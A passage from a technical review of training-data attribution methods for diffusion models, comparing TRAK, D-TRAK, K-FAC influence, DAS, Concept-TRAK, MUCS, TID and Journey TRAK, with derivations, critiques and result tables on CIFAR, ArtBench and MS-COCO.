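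None of this shows that the definition of the curvature caused the difference. TRAK compresses each gradient to 32,768 numbers, while K-FAC influence uses nearly full-length gradients from a 38.3-million-parameter network. K-FAC also treats the layers as independent, whereas TRAK's random projection mixes them. It also takes more computation, about four hours on CIFAR-2 compared with an hour and forty minutes for TRAK.

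In another experiment on CIFAR-2, Mlodozeniec and colleagues changed only the curvature definition. They kept the layer-by-layer method and replaced the Gauss–Newton matrix with an empirical Fisher, which puts the true noise back in. The LDS fell from 26.7 to 25.2. In K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, the same change lowered it from 20.6 to 17.6. TRAK trails K-FAC influence by 16.4 points on this dataset, so the true noise in the curvature seems to explain only a small part of the gap.

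They suggest that the difference is small because their version of the empirical Fisher already avoids another defect of TRAK's. TRAK averages an image's gradients over 250 draws of timestep and noise before taking one outer product, so each image adds only one direction to the matrix. Their version takes the outer products before averaging. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The empirical Fisher scored only 6.2 in a variant called K-FAC-reduce, which keeps TRAK's order of averaging for it. But the Gauss–Newton matrix, which does not average first, scored just 7.5 in the same variant, so most of the loss comes from something the two share, probably K-FAC-reduce's summing over positions in the image within each layer.

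A shortage of directions can't fully explain the gap either. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, more than the 32,768 projected dimensions, so TRAK's matrix can have full rank, yet TRAK still scored 8.9 against 22.6. But with only about one and a half outer products per dimension, the matrix may be invertible and still be a very poor estimate.

I think K-FAC influence does well mainly because of how it builds and inverts the matrix, and that leaving out the true noise helps modestly. A later paper, *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), also approximates the Gauss–Newton matrix layer by layer, and rescales each example's gradient factors in every layer so that examples with large gradients don't dominate.

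### Sensitivity to damping

The bracketed scores in the table are a reason to treat the whole comparison with caution. All these methods use damping, which adds a multiple of the identity, λI, to the matrix before inverting it. The TRAK paper recommends no damping, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues took the smallest numerically stable λ, 10⁻⁹, as the default for TRAK and D-TRAK. They used 10⁻⁸ for K-FAC influence.

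At these defaults, D-TRAK falls to 1.0 or below and does worse than TRAK on every dataset. Its advantage appears only after tuning λ against retrained networks. K-FAC influence loses at most 2.2 points.

One can see why damping matters by rewriting the score. When the loss weight is 1, as in both TRAK with the simple loss and D-TRAK, the scores for a query z are the coefficients a_i that minimise

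‖φ(z) − Σ_i a_i φ(z_i)‖² + λ Σ_i a_i².

This is ridge regression, which here rebuilds the query's gradient from the training gradients while keeping the coefficients small. If many training gradients are nearly alike and λ is tiny, the regression can fit noise by giving one image a huge positive coefficient and its neighbour a huge negative one.

D-TRAK may need more damping because its training gradients are more alike. At a minimum of the training loss, the loss gradients of all the training images sum to zero, so they can't all share a large common component. Square-function gradients don't have to sum to zero. Even if this guess is wrong, D-TRAK's collapse is hard for the curvature explanation to account for, because one would expect a better curvature matrix to need less damping.

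### The other end of the interpolation

When Zheng and colleagues interpolated between functions, the LDS rose as η approached either 0 or 1, where η = 1 is the square function. At η = 0, the vector multiplying J is −2ε, which contains the raw noise but not the prediction. Any explanation that works only for the square function is therefore incomplete.

The noise explanation fits poorly here if it means that a random target degrades the gradient, because at η = 0 the only target is the random one. The residual explanation fits better because the raw noise doesn't shrink as the network improves.

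The curvature explanation seems to pass easily. If ε were independent of J, the outer products would average to

E[Jᵀε εᵀJ] = E[JᵀJ],

because the entries of ε are independent with variance 1. Up to a constant, this is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the same identity to estimate their matrix, but with a fresh random vector in place of ε. Applying it to η = 0 is an inference from their formula, and no experiment has tested it.

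The inference fails because J is the network's Jacobian at the noisy image x_t, which contains ε. J therefore changes with the noise, especially at late timesteps, where x_t is almost entirely noise. If J and ε were independent, Jᵀε would average to zero for every image. With separate draws of noise for each image, the query and training gradients would then contain only sampling error, and the scores would be random even with a perfect kernel matrix. The high LDS at η = 0 is therefore possible only because J depends on ε.

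Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, gives what is left after averaging over the noise at timestep t:

E[Jᵀε] = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇_θ E[Σ_k ∂ε_θ,k/∂x_t,k].

The sum measures how strongly each entry of the predicted noise responds to the matching entry of the noisy image. The sum depends on the image, so its gradient can identify related training examples. The gradient of the simple loss is the square function's gradient minus twice the sum's gradient. In a well-trained network these two terms nearly cancel, no matter how many draws are averaged. That would explain why more timesteps don't close the gap on CIFAR-2, and it is the strongest argument I can see for the residual explanation. It doesn't explain why the small difference, which the influence formula requires, should predict retraining worse than either large term.

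The average function is another problem for the curvature explanation. It weights every output entry equally, so its outer products have a matrix of ones where the Gauss–Newton matrix has the identity, and they measure curvature in only one direction of the output. Yet the average function scored 30.39 on held-out photographs with 1,000 timesteps, only two points below the square function. A corrected kernel matrix is therefore very unlikely to be the main reason for the average function's success.

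### Swapping one function at a time

D-TRAK changes the query, training and kernel functions together, so the obvious experiment is to change them separately. Using either the simple loss or the square function for each of the three gives eight combinations, two of which are TRAK and D-TRAK. The other six could be tested without new training by projecting both sets of gradients with the same random matrix, recombining them, and evaluating the scores against the networks already retrained for the LDS.

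The most informative experiment would use the square function only in the kernel matrix. If D-TRAK works by correcting the curvature, this change should match or outperform D-TRAK, because the query and training gradients would also be correct. If the problem is the residual or noisy gradients, the change should help little, and the square function should instead help when used for the query and training gradients. Another experiment could build the kernel from projected gradients Jᵀη, where η is a fresh random vector. This would give TRAK an estimate of the Gauss–Newton matrix and separate the effect of how curvature is defined from the effects of projection.

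Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the query-only swap, though with K-FAC influence. They used the square function for the query, kept the simple loss for the training gradients, and tried to predict the loss at each of ten timesteps on CIFAR-2. The LDS ranged from −12.8 to 2.6, compared with 11.1 to 59.4 when the query function was the loss they were predicting. They also plotted a query-only run of TRAK on CIFAR-10 as one curve in a damping sweep, but did not discuss it.

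The square function is therefore not a better query function by itself. Its gradient seems to be useful only when the training gradients come from the same function, which makes sense if the score is a regression of one on the other. D-TRAK's advantage could then come from the kernel matrix, the pairing of query and training gradients, or both, but none of the papers discussed here has tested them separately.

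## What to measure about a generated image

The simple loss has been the usual target, largely because Zheng and colleagues measured it on their retrained networks and later papers followed them. But few people who want an attribution care about denoising error. An artist may want to know whether the model would have been less likely to produce a picture if it had not been trained on her work. A developer may ask whether the same prompt and random seed would still give the same picture, and the owner of a cartoon character may care only about the character in it. These questions require different targets, and the targets that match them most closely tend to be the hardest to compute.

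### The probability of the image

For Mlodozeniec and colleagues, the most natural question is how the training examples influenced the probability of generating the image. In a copyright dispute, for instance, one could ask whether the image would have been much less likely without certain works. The target is then the marginal log-probability,

log p_θ(x_0) = log ∫ p(x_T) ∏_t p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) dx_1 … dx_T.

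Here p(x_T) is the distribution of the starting noise, and each p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the probability of one denoising step. The integral is intractable because it runs over every path from noise to the image. An exact method exists for samplers that add no noise during denoising, but it yields a probability density. Images don't have one because their pixels take whole-number values, so the usual remedy is to add a little random noise to every pixel of the training images. Even then, the result generally differs from the probability under a sampler that does add noise during denoising, and its gradient is difficult to compute.

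Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore consider three proxies. One is the ELBO. Leaving aside the term for the final reconstruction, its negative is

Σ_t w_t E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + constant,

where w_t is the ELBO's weight for timestep t. The ELBO is only a lower bound, and retraining can change the gap between the bound and the log-probability as well as the log-probability itself.

The simple loss is the same sum with equal weights. It requires nothing extra, but it is harder to interpret because the loss on an image can fall without the image becoming more probable.

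The remaining proxy is the probability of the sampling trajectory, the sequence of noisy images that the sampler actually passed through:

log p_θ(x_0, …, x_T) = log p(x_T) + Σ_t log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t).

The log-probability of the sampling path is easy to evaluate if someone saved the intermediate images, because each step is Gaussian. But it describes only one of the many paths that could have led to the same image. Averaging its gradient over the model's paths that end in x_0 gives the gradient of the marginal log-probability, by a standard identity, so a single saved path gives an unbiased but probably very noisy estimate of that gradient. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the other three quantities as targets in their LDS experiments.

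In one of them, replacing the ELBO with the simple loss in the query place alone gave better predictions of both the ELBO and the marginal log-probability. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with TRAK, although they changed the function in all three places.

Both query gradients are weighted sums of the same per-timestep gradients, so the ELBO's weights must be causing its worse results. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues and σ_t² equal to β_t, the first 20 of the 1,000 timesteps get more than a fifth of the total weight. Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate each gradient from 250 random draws. If they sample timesteps uniformly, only about five draws fall in that range, and those few could dominate the estimate. Another possible cause is poor predictions at the cleanest timesteps, which would fit their finding that the losses at noisier timesteps are better query functions.

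### What removing half the data does

A target is of little use for attribution if it hardly changes with the training data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on independent subsets of CIFAR-10 of various sizes and measured the log-probability of generated images under each model. The values differed between models trained on small subsets, but above a certain subset size they were nearly the same whichever images the subset contained, even when it left out half of the training set. For almost any pair of images, two models trained on these larger subsets gave the higher log-probability to the same image. The ELBO and the simple loss behaved similarly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues relate this to an earlier finding by Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2024) that diffusion models trained on separate, sufficiently large subsets generate nearly identical images from the same seed.

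Taken at face value, this means that no single artist in a large training set made any picture noticeably more probable. This is partly because the data was removed at random. A random half of CIFAR-10 still contains about 2,500 cars, which can substitute for the missing ones, whereas deleting everything that resembles a picture could have a much larger effect. The choice of subset still has a repeatable effect that can be attributed, though it is small compared with the differences between images. Without such an effect, exact retraining could not have reached an LDS of 41.2 on CIFAR-10.

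Influence functions also often get the direction of the effect wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random halves of CIFAR-2 and CIFAR-10 and compared the actual change in loss on 50 generated images with the change that K-FAC influence predicted. The loss rose in the vast majority of cases, but the method predicted rises and falls about equally often. On CIFAR-2, the losses at timesteps 1, 50 and 100 rose every time. The predicted changes were also too large, whereas earlier work on supervised models had found them too small.

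The even split follows from the formula. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. The scores are linear in those gradients, so they also sum to zero, and the total for a random half is as likely to be positive as negative. The rise in the actual loss must come from something the linear formula leaves out. One likely source is that the original network fits the picture unusually well because it generated it, so most changes to the network make the fit worse.

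The LDS cannot detect this failure, because a rise common to all the subsets doesn't change their ranking. The failure would matter a lot in a payment scheme, where a negative score implies that an artist's work made the picture less likely.

### The predicted noise itself

Lin and colleagues object to measuring any loss. The loss measures how far a model's prediction is from the true noise, so the difference between two models' losses doesn't measure how far apart their predictions are. Suppose the true noise is (1, −1), the original network predicts (0.9, −1.1), and a retrained network predicts (1.1, −0.9). Both predictions have a squared error of 0.02, so the loss is unchanged, even though the squared distance between them is 0.08.

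They put the argument in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let p be the distribution of the original model, p′ that of the retrained model and q that of the data. Then

KL(p‖q) − KL(p′‖q) = KL(p‖p′) + ∫(p − p′) log(p′/q).

The left-hand side corresponds to the difference in losses, and KL(p‖p′) is the intended direct comparison. The printed equation has −log q where it should have log(p′/q), so it is missing the log p′ term, but the conclusion that the data distribution gets mixed in still holds after the correction.

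Their method, the Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS), therefore aims at KL(p‖p′). For Gaussian denoising steps with the same variance, this divergence becomes a weighted sum of squared differences between the two noise predictions. Dropping the weights gives the target

E‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ′(x_t, t)‖²,

where θ′ are the parameters after retraining without one example and x_t is a noised version of the generated image. With the ELBO's weights restored, and with x_t taken from the original model's own sampling paths, the same expression is the average fall in the trajectory's log-probability, so DAS is closer to that proxy than it looks.

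To avoid retraining, Lin and colleagues first linearise the network, which turns the difference in predictions into J(θ − θ′), where J is the Jacobian of the predicted noise at the generated image. They then estimate θ − θ′ with a single Newton step, as in TRAK. For training example i, the result is

E‖J (Σ_j J_jᵀJ_j)⁻¹ J_iᵀ r_i / (1 − h_i)‖²,

where r_i is the residual ε_θ − ε on the training example and h_i is its leverage. They write h_i as a number, though for a vector output it should be a matrix. Apart from this correction, the vector inside the norm is the ordinary influence of example i on every entry of the predicted noise, with Gauss–Newton curvature. As derived, then, DAS uses matched functions throughout, for a target that is a vector.

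DAS had a higher LDS than D-TRAK on every dataset. The table gives the scores in per cent with 100 timesteps and the simple loss as the target.

| Dataset | D-TRAK, held-out | DAS, held-out | D-TRAK, generated | DAS, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 33.74 | 43.08 | 25.67 | 30.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.56 | 33.23 | 16.11 | 23.69 |
| CelebA | 28.69 | 33.79 | 21.47 | 30.68 |
| ArtBench-2 | 32.38 | 40.77 | 26.53 | 32.31 |
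| ArtBench-5 | 27.46 | 37.67 | 23.85 | 32.77 |

DAS with ten timesteps also beat D-TRAK with a hundred in eight of these ten comparisons. DAS did better in the test of deleting the 1,000 highest-scoring images, with a pixel distance on CIFAR-2 of 10.58 against 8.97 for D-TRAK.

Lin and colleagues also tested directly whether the predicted noise tracks the generated image better than the loss does. They removed 1,000 random images from CIFAR-2, retrained the model, and regenerated an image from the same seed, repeating this to get 60 before-and-after pairs. The pixel distance within a pair correlated at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise but only 0.257 with the change in loss. In two of the five pairs whose images differed most, the loss changed by only 0.0007.

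The result is in the expected direction, but with 60 pairs the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.26 to 0.66 and 0.00 to 0.48. The comparison also favours the predicted noise, because a sampler builds the image from its noise predictions, so a correlation of 0.485 is surprisingly low.

### Where the argument for DAS is weak

Lin and colleagues' explanation for the success of the square function does not fit several results. They say their analysis explains it because the function leaves out the true noise and so removes the influence of the data distribution. But the square function compares only squared lengths, which can be equal even when the vectors differ. In the example above, (0.9, −1.1) and (1.1, −0.9) both have a squared length of 2.02, so the square function misses the change just as the loss does. Zheng and colleagues also found a near-zero LDS when they used D-TRAK's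 scores to predict the square function on retrained models. And D-TRAK works well at the other end of their interpolation, where the true noise supplies all the weights.

There is a further gap between what DAS aims at and the simple loss, which Lin and colleagues use as the LDS target. They argue in an appendix that the two targets rank retrained models alike. Writing d for ε_θ − ε_θ′, the change in loss is

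L(θ) − L(θ′) = E‖d‖² − 2E[d · (ε − ε_θ′)].

They set the last term to zero, reasoning that the retrained network is the best possible predictor, so its errors are uncorrelated with anything computable from the noisy image. (They print a plus sign before this term, which does not affect the argument.) That leaves L(θ) − L(θ′) = E‖d‖², which is never negative, so removing data could never raise the loss, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues observed nearly the opposite.

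Treating the original network as the best predictor instead gives the right sign, since the loss then rises by E‖d‖² after retraining. This assumption is more reasonable for images that the original network generated. However, a best predictor's errors cancel only on average over a distribution of images, while the LDS ranks retrained models separately for each image, so the extra term need not vanish. DAS does achieve a high LDS in experiments, but this result does not follow from the derivation.

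Squared lengths also hide the direction of an effect, and they don't sum to the squared length of the combined effect. The second problem is large at the scale of the LDS. Removing half of CIFAR-2 removes 2,500 images, and the squared length of their combined effect contains 2,500 squares and about three million products between pairs. The sum of DAS scores includes only the squares. Still, a score that is never negative may suit a loss that nearly always rises when images are removed, which could partly explain the success of DAS.

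It is also unclear how much of the vector DAS uses in practice. For CIFAR-10, J has 3,072 rows, and each row needs its own backward pass. Lin and colleagues criticise the square function for collapsing the output into one number, yet when they describe the random projection, they treat each image's gradient as a single vector with one entry per parameter. Later papers disagree about which scalar DAS differentiates to get that gradient. *Concept-TRAK* describes it as a 1-norm of the predicted noise, while *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* lists the denoising loss. If DAS does differentiate a scalar, Lin and colleagues' objection to scalars applies to their own method, and squaring the result mainly discards the sign.

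### One concept in the picture

The targets so far concern the whole picture. For a pencil drawing of the cartoon character Pikachu, they tend to pick out other pencil drawings, which are of little interest to the company that owns Pikachu. Park and colleagues propose measuring the expected presence of a concept c,

p_θ(c) = E_{x_0}[p(c | x_0)],

where x_0 ranges either over everything the model generates for a prompt or over one particular picture. In the first case, the gradient would have to pass through the whole sampling process. In the second, there is nothing to differentiate if an outside classifier supplies p(c | x_0), because the picture is fixed and the classifier does not depend on θ.

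They get around this by using the diffusion model as its own classifier. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more Pikachu-like is proportional to the difference between the noise predictions with and without "Pikachu" in the prompt. The query gradient is then proportional to Jᵀv, with

v = ε_θ(x_t; c) − ε_θ(x_t; c₋),

where c is the full prompt, "pencil drawing of Pikachu", and c₋ is "pencil drawing".

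For a training image x_i, the gradient has the same form with a different vector,

v = ∇_{x_t} ‖x̂_0 − x_i‖²,

where x̂_0 is the network's guess at the clean image behind x_t. When x_t is a noised copy of x_i, the difference x̂_0 − x_i is just the residual of the simple loss on another scale. Taking the gradient with respect to x_t multiplies it by the derivative of x̂_0 in the noisy image. Park and colleagues argue that this keeps the result close to directions in which realistic images vary. Concept-TRAK therefore does not discard the residual, but filters it through the network first.

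To obtain these gradients, Park and colleagues define two losses and treat part of each as a constant when differentiating. The values of these losses are meaningless by themselves, so measuring them on retrained models would not be useful, and Park and colleagues consider the LDS inapplicable to concepts. Instead, they check whether the ten highest-scoring training images contain the concept.

In one test, a model trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles was asked to generate a red triangle. D-TRAK and DAS always retrieved triangles but never red shapes, because each gives only one ranking of the training data per generated image. Concept-TRAK can rank the data separately for shape and colour, and was right 80% of the time for shape and 90% for colour. For smiling men with glasses, a combination missing from the training portraits, Concept-TRAK averaged 97%, against 67% for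 DAS and 30% for D-TRAK. For combinations in the training data, DAS did slightly better than Concept-TRAK, at 96% against 92%.

The ablation from the previous section, on finding the images behind a learned concept, also partly separates the effects of the two new losses. TRAK with the standard diffusion loss had a recall of 0.04. Changing the query loss raised it to 0.261, and changing the training loss as well raised it to 0.335, so most of the gain came from changing what the query loss measures. However, a method can score well on all these tests by finding images that show the concept, which an image classifier could do without access to the model. The tests don't establish that the model would draw the concept worse if it were trained without those images.

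### Unlearning the picture

*Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (May 2026) proposes MUCS, a method that makes a copy of the model forget the generated image, then measures how much worse the copy has become on each training image. The influence formula gives this approach some support. With the simple loss as the query function, ∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z_i) is symmetric in z and z_i, so to first order, forgetting the generated image should raise the loss on a training image as much as forgetting that training image would raise the loss on the generated image.

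The forgetting step fine-tunes the copy to keep its loss low on the training set while raising its loss on the picture. It stops when the loss on the picture reaches 95% of that of an untrained network. That is a large change, so the first-order argument is only a rough guide. The score of a training image is then the average over 100 noise draws of

(L_2 − L_1) / (|L_2| + |L_1|),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. L_1 and L_2 are the losses of the original model and the copy on the same noisy version of the image. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09, so images that were hard to denoise all along don't dominate. Every training image gets the same 100 draws, which come from the sampler's own schedule without its cleanest 30%.

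The MUCS paper bases its evaluation on the developer's question from the start of this section. For each of 20 generated pictures, it removes the 2% of training images that the attribution method ranks highest, retrains the model from scratch, and generates the picture again from the same seed. Removing up to 40% of the data at random leaves the pictures very similar, so a larger change suggests that the method found images that influenced the picture. The paper reports an AUC, which is the probability that a picture changed more after the method's removals than after random ones. An AUC of 0.5 means the method did no better than random.

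MUCS averaged 0.897 across four measures of image similarity on CIFAR-10, against 0.786 for DAS and 0.702 for D-TRAK. This weakens Lin and colleagues' case against losses, since MUCS measures only losses and was better than DAS at finding the training images that change the generated image. How the loss is measured seems to matter more. In an ablation on MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, using different noise draws for the losses lowered the AUC by 19%, and replacing the normalised difference with plain subtraction lowered it by about 6%.

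The test pools the removals for all 20 pictures, so a picture can change because of images that a method selected for a different one. It also counts any change as a success, even if the removed images had only kept the model from generating something else.

### Score discrepancy

The distillation paper, from September 2026 and with several of the same authors, returns to the target of DAS under a different justification. In diffusion models, the "score" is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. It has nothing to do with attribution scores, and the sampler follows it from noise to picture. The paper defines the influence of a training example as the expected squared change in this score around the generated picture when the example is absent:

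E[w_σ ‖F_θ(x_σ) − F_θ′(x_σ)‖²],

where F is the network's output, x_σ is the picture with noise of scale σ, and w_σ is a weight for that scale. For a noise predictor, this is the DAS target with weights. The new derivation also covers networks that predict something else, such as the clean image.

The practical method, called TID, moves a long way from this definition. It replaces the vector output with the sum of its entries, so a change of (0.2, −0.2) would count as no change. It then drops the residual, the leverage and the weights, which leaves

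E[(g(z)ᵀ G⁻¹ g(z_i))²],

where g is the gradient of the summed output and G is the average of g gᵀ over the training set, approximated layer by layer. Up to scale, g is the gradient of the average function that Zheng and colleagues tried, so a derivation that starts from a well-motivated target ends with a mismatched function. Besides rescaling the gradient factors, TID uses the same noise for the picture and the training images.

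A second method, TIDE, trains a small network to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's internal activations. It needs no gradients once trained, and each query takes milliseconds. The table gives the average AUC from the distillation paper, which uses the same test as MUCS.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
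| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

The standard errors of these averages range from 0.007 to 0.035, so TID's lead over DAS is clear only on ArtBench-10. On CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, the lead is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. TID and MUCS are close enough on CIFAR-10 that either could be better.

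An ablation on CIFAR-10 changed only the function that TID differentiates. The AUC was 0.835 with the summed output, 0.814 with its squared length and 0.757 with the denoising loss. The difference between the first two is too small to distinguish from random variation. The loss came last again, even though the squared length here is not D-TRAK's square function, because the network in these experiments predicts the clean image. Keeping the summed output but giving each image its own noise draws lowered the AUC to 0.758, about the same as with the loss.

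## How attribution differs across denoising timesteps

The simple loss averages over all the noise levels at which a diffusion model learns to denoise. Each timestep also has a loss of its own,

L_t(x) = E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

where the average runs over the noise alone. With 1,000 timesteps there are 1,000 such functions for a single picture, and any of them could be the target. They all depend on the same parameters, so a training image can lower some of them and raise others.

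The TRAK score is linear in the query gradient, so the score for the average loss is the average of the per-timestep scores. Averaging therefore loses nothing if the goal is to predict the average loss. But a training image that scores +5 at half the timesteps and −5 at the other half gets the same average as one with no effect at any timestep. Treating the average as the training image's overall influence on a picture assumes that such cancellation is rare or unimportant.

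Removing an image from the training set removes it at every timestep, even if the target is only the loss at timestep 300. The matched score for a single timestep therefore combines the query gradient ∇L_t with training gradients and curvature that cover all timesteps.

### Journey TRAK

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) uses this combination in a method known as Journey TRAK. At each step, the method attributes p_θ(·|x_t), the distribution of final pictures that would result from resuming the sampler many times from the current noisy image x_t, rather than the finished picture itself. At t = T this distribution covers everything the model can generate, and at t = 0 it contains only the finished picture. Changes in the distribution from one step to the next show what each step determined about the final picture.

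Some features of an image are determined over a short range of denoising steps. For one generated picture of a horse, Georgiev and colleagues resumed sampling from intermediate images and ran a classifier on the results. The share classified as horses rose steeply between steps 650 and 500. To learn which training images made the picture a horse, one would therefore look at the attribution scores for those steps. Attributing individual steps is also practical because the gradient of one step needs only one backward pass through the network.

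The output function they would like to use is the likelihood of pictures drawn from p_θ(·|x_t), but it is too expensive, so they make two substitutions. They replace the sampled pictures with x̂_0, the network's one-step guess at the clean image behind x_t, and they replace the likelihood with a denoising loss at the same timestep:

f_t = Σ_k ‖ε_k − ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x̂_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_k, t)‖²,

with 20 fresh draws of noise ε_k. Apart from scale, this is an estimate of L_t for the guess x̂_0. The guess approximates the average of all the pictures that could still result, so early in sampling it is a blur. The loss on a blur may say little about the likelihood of the sharp pictures it stands for, and Georgiev and colleagues name better proxies as a way to improve the method.

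The highest-scoring training images tend to resemble the generated picture at every step, while the most negative ones change more between steps. In the horse example, the top positive images began to show horses at around step 575, and after about step 500 the top negative images did too. Georgiev and colleagues explain that by then the picture was certain to be a horse, so a negative image could only work against features that were still undecided, such as the horse's colour.

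The same training image can rank near the top at one timestep and near the bottom at another. For a generated red car on a grey background, a training photograph of a red car on grass had the highest score at the early steps and the lowest at later ones, possibly because of its background. Across many generated pictures, training images among the top at one step were no less likely than others to be among the bottom at another. Scores for steps 500 or more apart were almost uncorrelated.

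Scores from different timesteps correlate weakly, which is a reason to be cautious about averaging them. Noise could account for part of this, since two noisy estimates of the same quantity also correlate weakly. Computing the scores for a single timestep twice, with separate sets of models, would show how high the correlation could be given that noise.

### Testing the scores step by step

Georgiev and colleagues computed the LDS separately at every hundredth step, with f_t as the target. They used 100 random halves of each dataset and five networks per half. On both CIFAR-10 and MS-COCO, only their scores predicted f_t along the whole trajectory. Pixel-space similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially near the start of sampling, where the images are noisiest.

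They also ran a removal test that does not depend on f_t. For each of 50 pictures, they removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images with the highest scores at step 400 and retrained. They then sampled 5,000 pictures from the same x_400, using the retrained network only between steps 400 and 300 and the original network afterwards. This range is short enough to keep the test local, but replacing the network for only a single step would have had too small an effect to measure. Removing the highest-scoring images changed the distribution of pictures more than removing the images most similar in pixels or in CLIP's vector space.

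A third test removed the training images that scored highest at step 300, retrained the network, and regenerated 60 pictures from the same seeds to see how the finished pictures changed. Networks trained separately on the same data produce nearly identical pictures from the same seed, so large changes can be attributed to the removals. Removing the highest-scoring images again changed the pictures more than removing images chosen by similarity did.

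Journey TRAK looks much weaker in later comparisons. Lin and colleagues, using the evaluation that Zheng and colleagues set up for D-TRAK, report an LDS of 12.21 for Journey TRAK and 15.87 for TRAK on generated CIFAR-2 images with 100 timesteps. On ArtBench-2 the scores are 11.41 and 20.02. The target in this evaluation is the simple loss of the finished picture, which Journey TRAK was not designed to predict. To get one score per training image, Lin and colleagues average Journey TRAK's scores over 50 sampling steps, so the scores for an image like the red car on grass largely cancel out. They also compute the query gradients on noisy images from the sampling path, while a query matched to this target would use noised copies of the finished picture. The low numbers are a reason not to average Journey TRAK's scores, but they don't measure how well it attributes individual steps.

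### Timesteps with large gradients

Averaging can also go wrong when some timesteps have much larger gradients than others. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, found this problem when they adapted TracIn, which has no kernel matrix and just multiplies gradients. The reasoning behind TracIn is that a gradient step on training example z_i changes the loss on z by roughly the learning rate times the inner product of their gradients. Adding up these products over training gives the total effect of z_i. Their version, Diffusion-TracIn, is

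Σ_k η_k ḡ_k(z)ᵀ∇L_{t_k}(z_i),

where k runs over saved checkpoints and η_k is the learning rate. The query gradient ḡ_k(z) is an average over timesteps and noise. The training gradient uses only t_k, the timestep that training happened to draw for z_i at that point, together with the noise drawn with it.

In a model trained on 10,000 ArtBench images, the loss gradients tended to be longer at noisier timesteps. This held both across images and for a single image evaluated at every timestep. An image therefore got large scores, positive or negative, for many unrelated queries if the timestep sampled for it had a long gradient. Xie and colleagues have no theory of why gradients are longer at noisier timesteps.

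To test how the timestep affects scores, they took 500 training images with scores near zero for some query and recomputed each score at the timestep where that image's gradient is longest. When ranked by the size of their scores, the images rose an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000. Images that start at the bottom can only go up, so even random new ranks would produce a large rise. If the 500 had been the lowest-ranked images, random new ranks would have raised them about 4,750 places on average. The test shows that scores depend heavily on the timestep, but separating the effect of gradient length from that of drawing a new timestep would require a comparison with ordinary timesteps.

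Which timesteps an image happens to draw matters less over a full training run. Over 200 epochs, each image draws about 200 timesteps, which would even out much of the difference, but TracIn typically uses only 3 to 20 checkpoints. TRAK avoids the problem by averaging each training gradient over many timesteps, although timesteps with large gradients still dominate the average.

Xie and colleagues propose Diffusion-ReTrac as a remedy, which divides every gradient by its length. It normalizes the query's gradient at each timestep before averaging, and the training example's gradient at the timestep drawn for it. To measure the effect, they took the ten highest-scoring training images for each of 16 test images and counted how many of the 160 were distinct.

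| Dataset | Distinct images, Diffusion-TracIn | Distinct images, Diffusion-ReTrac |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.6% | 90.0% |
| CelebA | 31.3% | 95.6% |
| ArtBench-2 | 29.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 85.6% |

Diffusion-ReTrac clearly stops the same few images from appearing everywhere, but this doesn't show that it finds the right ones, since random scores would also give nearly 100% distinct images.

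In a second experiment, where the right source is known, Xie and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. For aeroplane images, Diffusion-TracIn often ranked zeros as most influential and did worse than random selection. The zeros are outliers with long gradients, and the highly ranked zeros had also been sampled at timesteps that made their gradients even longer. Diffusion-ReTrac traced both kinds of image to the right source. This is better evidence than the first experiment, though telling an aeroplane from a zero is easy. Neither experiment measures an LDS, so they don't show whether shorter or longer gradients go with larger effects under retraining.

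### Every weighting is an output function

Dividing the query gradients by their lengths may look like a numerical clean-up, but it changes what the score predicts. For any fixed weights w_t,

Σ_t w_t ∇L_t(z) = ∇[Σ_t w_t L_t(z)],

so weighting the gradients is the same as choosing a weighted sum of losses as the query function. Equal weights give the simple loss and another set gives the negative ELBO. Using ten evenly spaced timesteps puts a tenth of the weight on each and none on the other 990. Diffusion-ReTrac sets w_t to one over the length of ∇L_t(z), which gives each picture its own query function.

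In an invented example, a picture's query gradient is (1, 0) at a nearly clean timestep and (0, 10) at a noisy one. Training image A has gradient (1, 0) and training image B has gradient (0, 1). Each training image's score is the plain inner product of its gradient with the weighted sum of the two query gradients.

| Weights (clean, noisy) | Weighted query gradient | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
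| Equal (1, 1) | (1, 10) | 1 | 10 |
| Clean timestep counts fifty times as much (50, 1) | (50, 10) | 50 | 10 |
| One over the gradient's length (1, 0.1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Every row uses the same network and images, but A ranks second in one, first in another and ties in the third. All three rankings are correct because each is based on a differently weighted loss.

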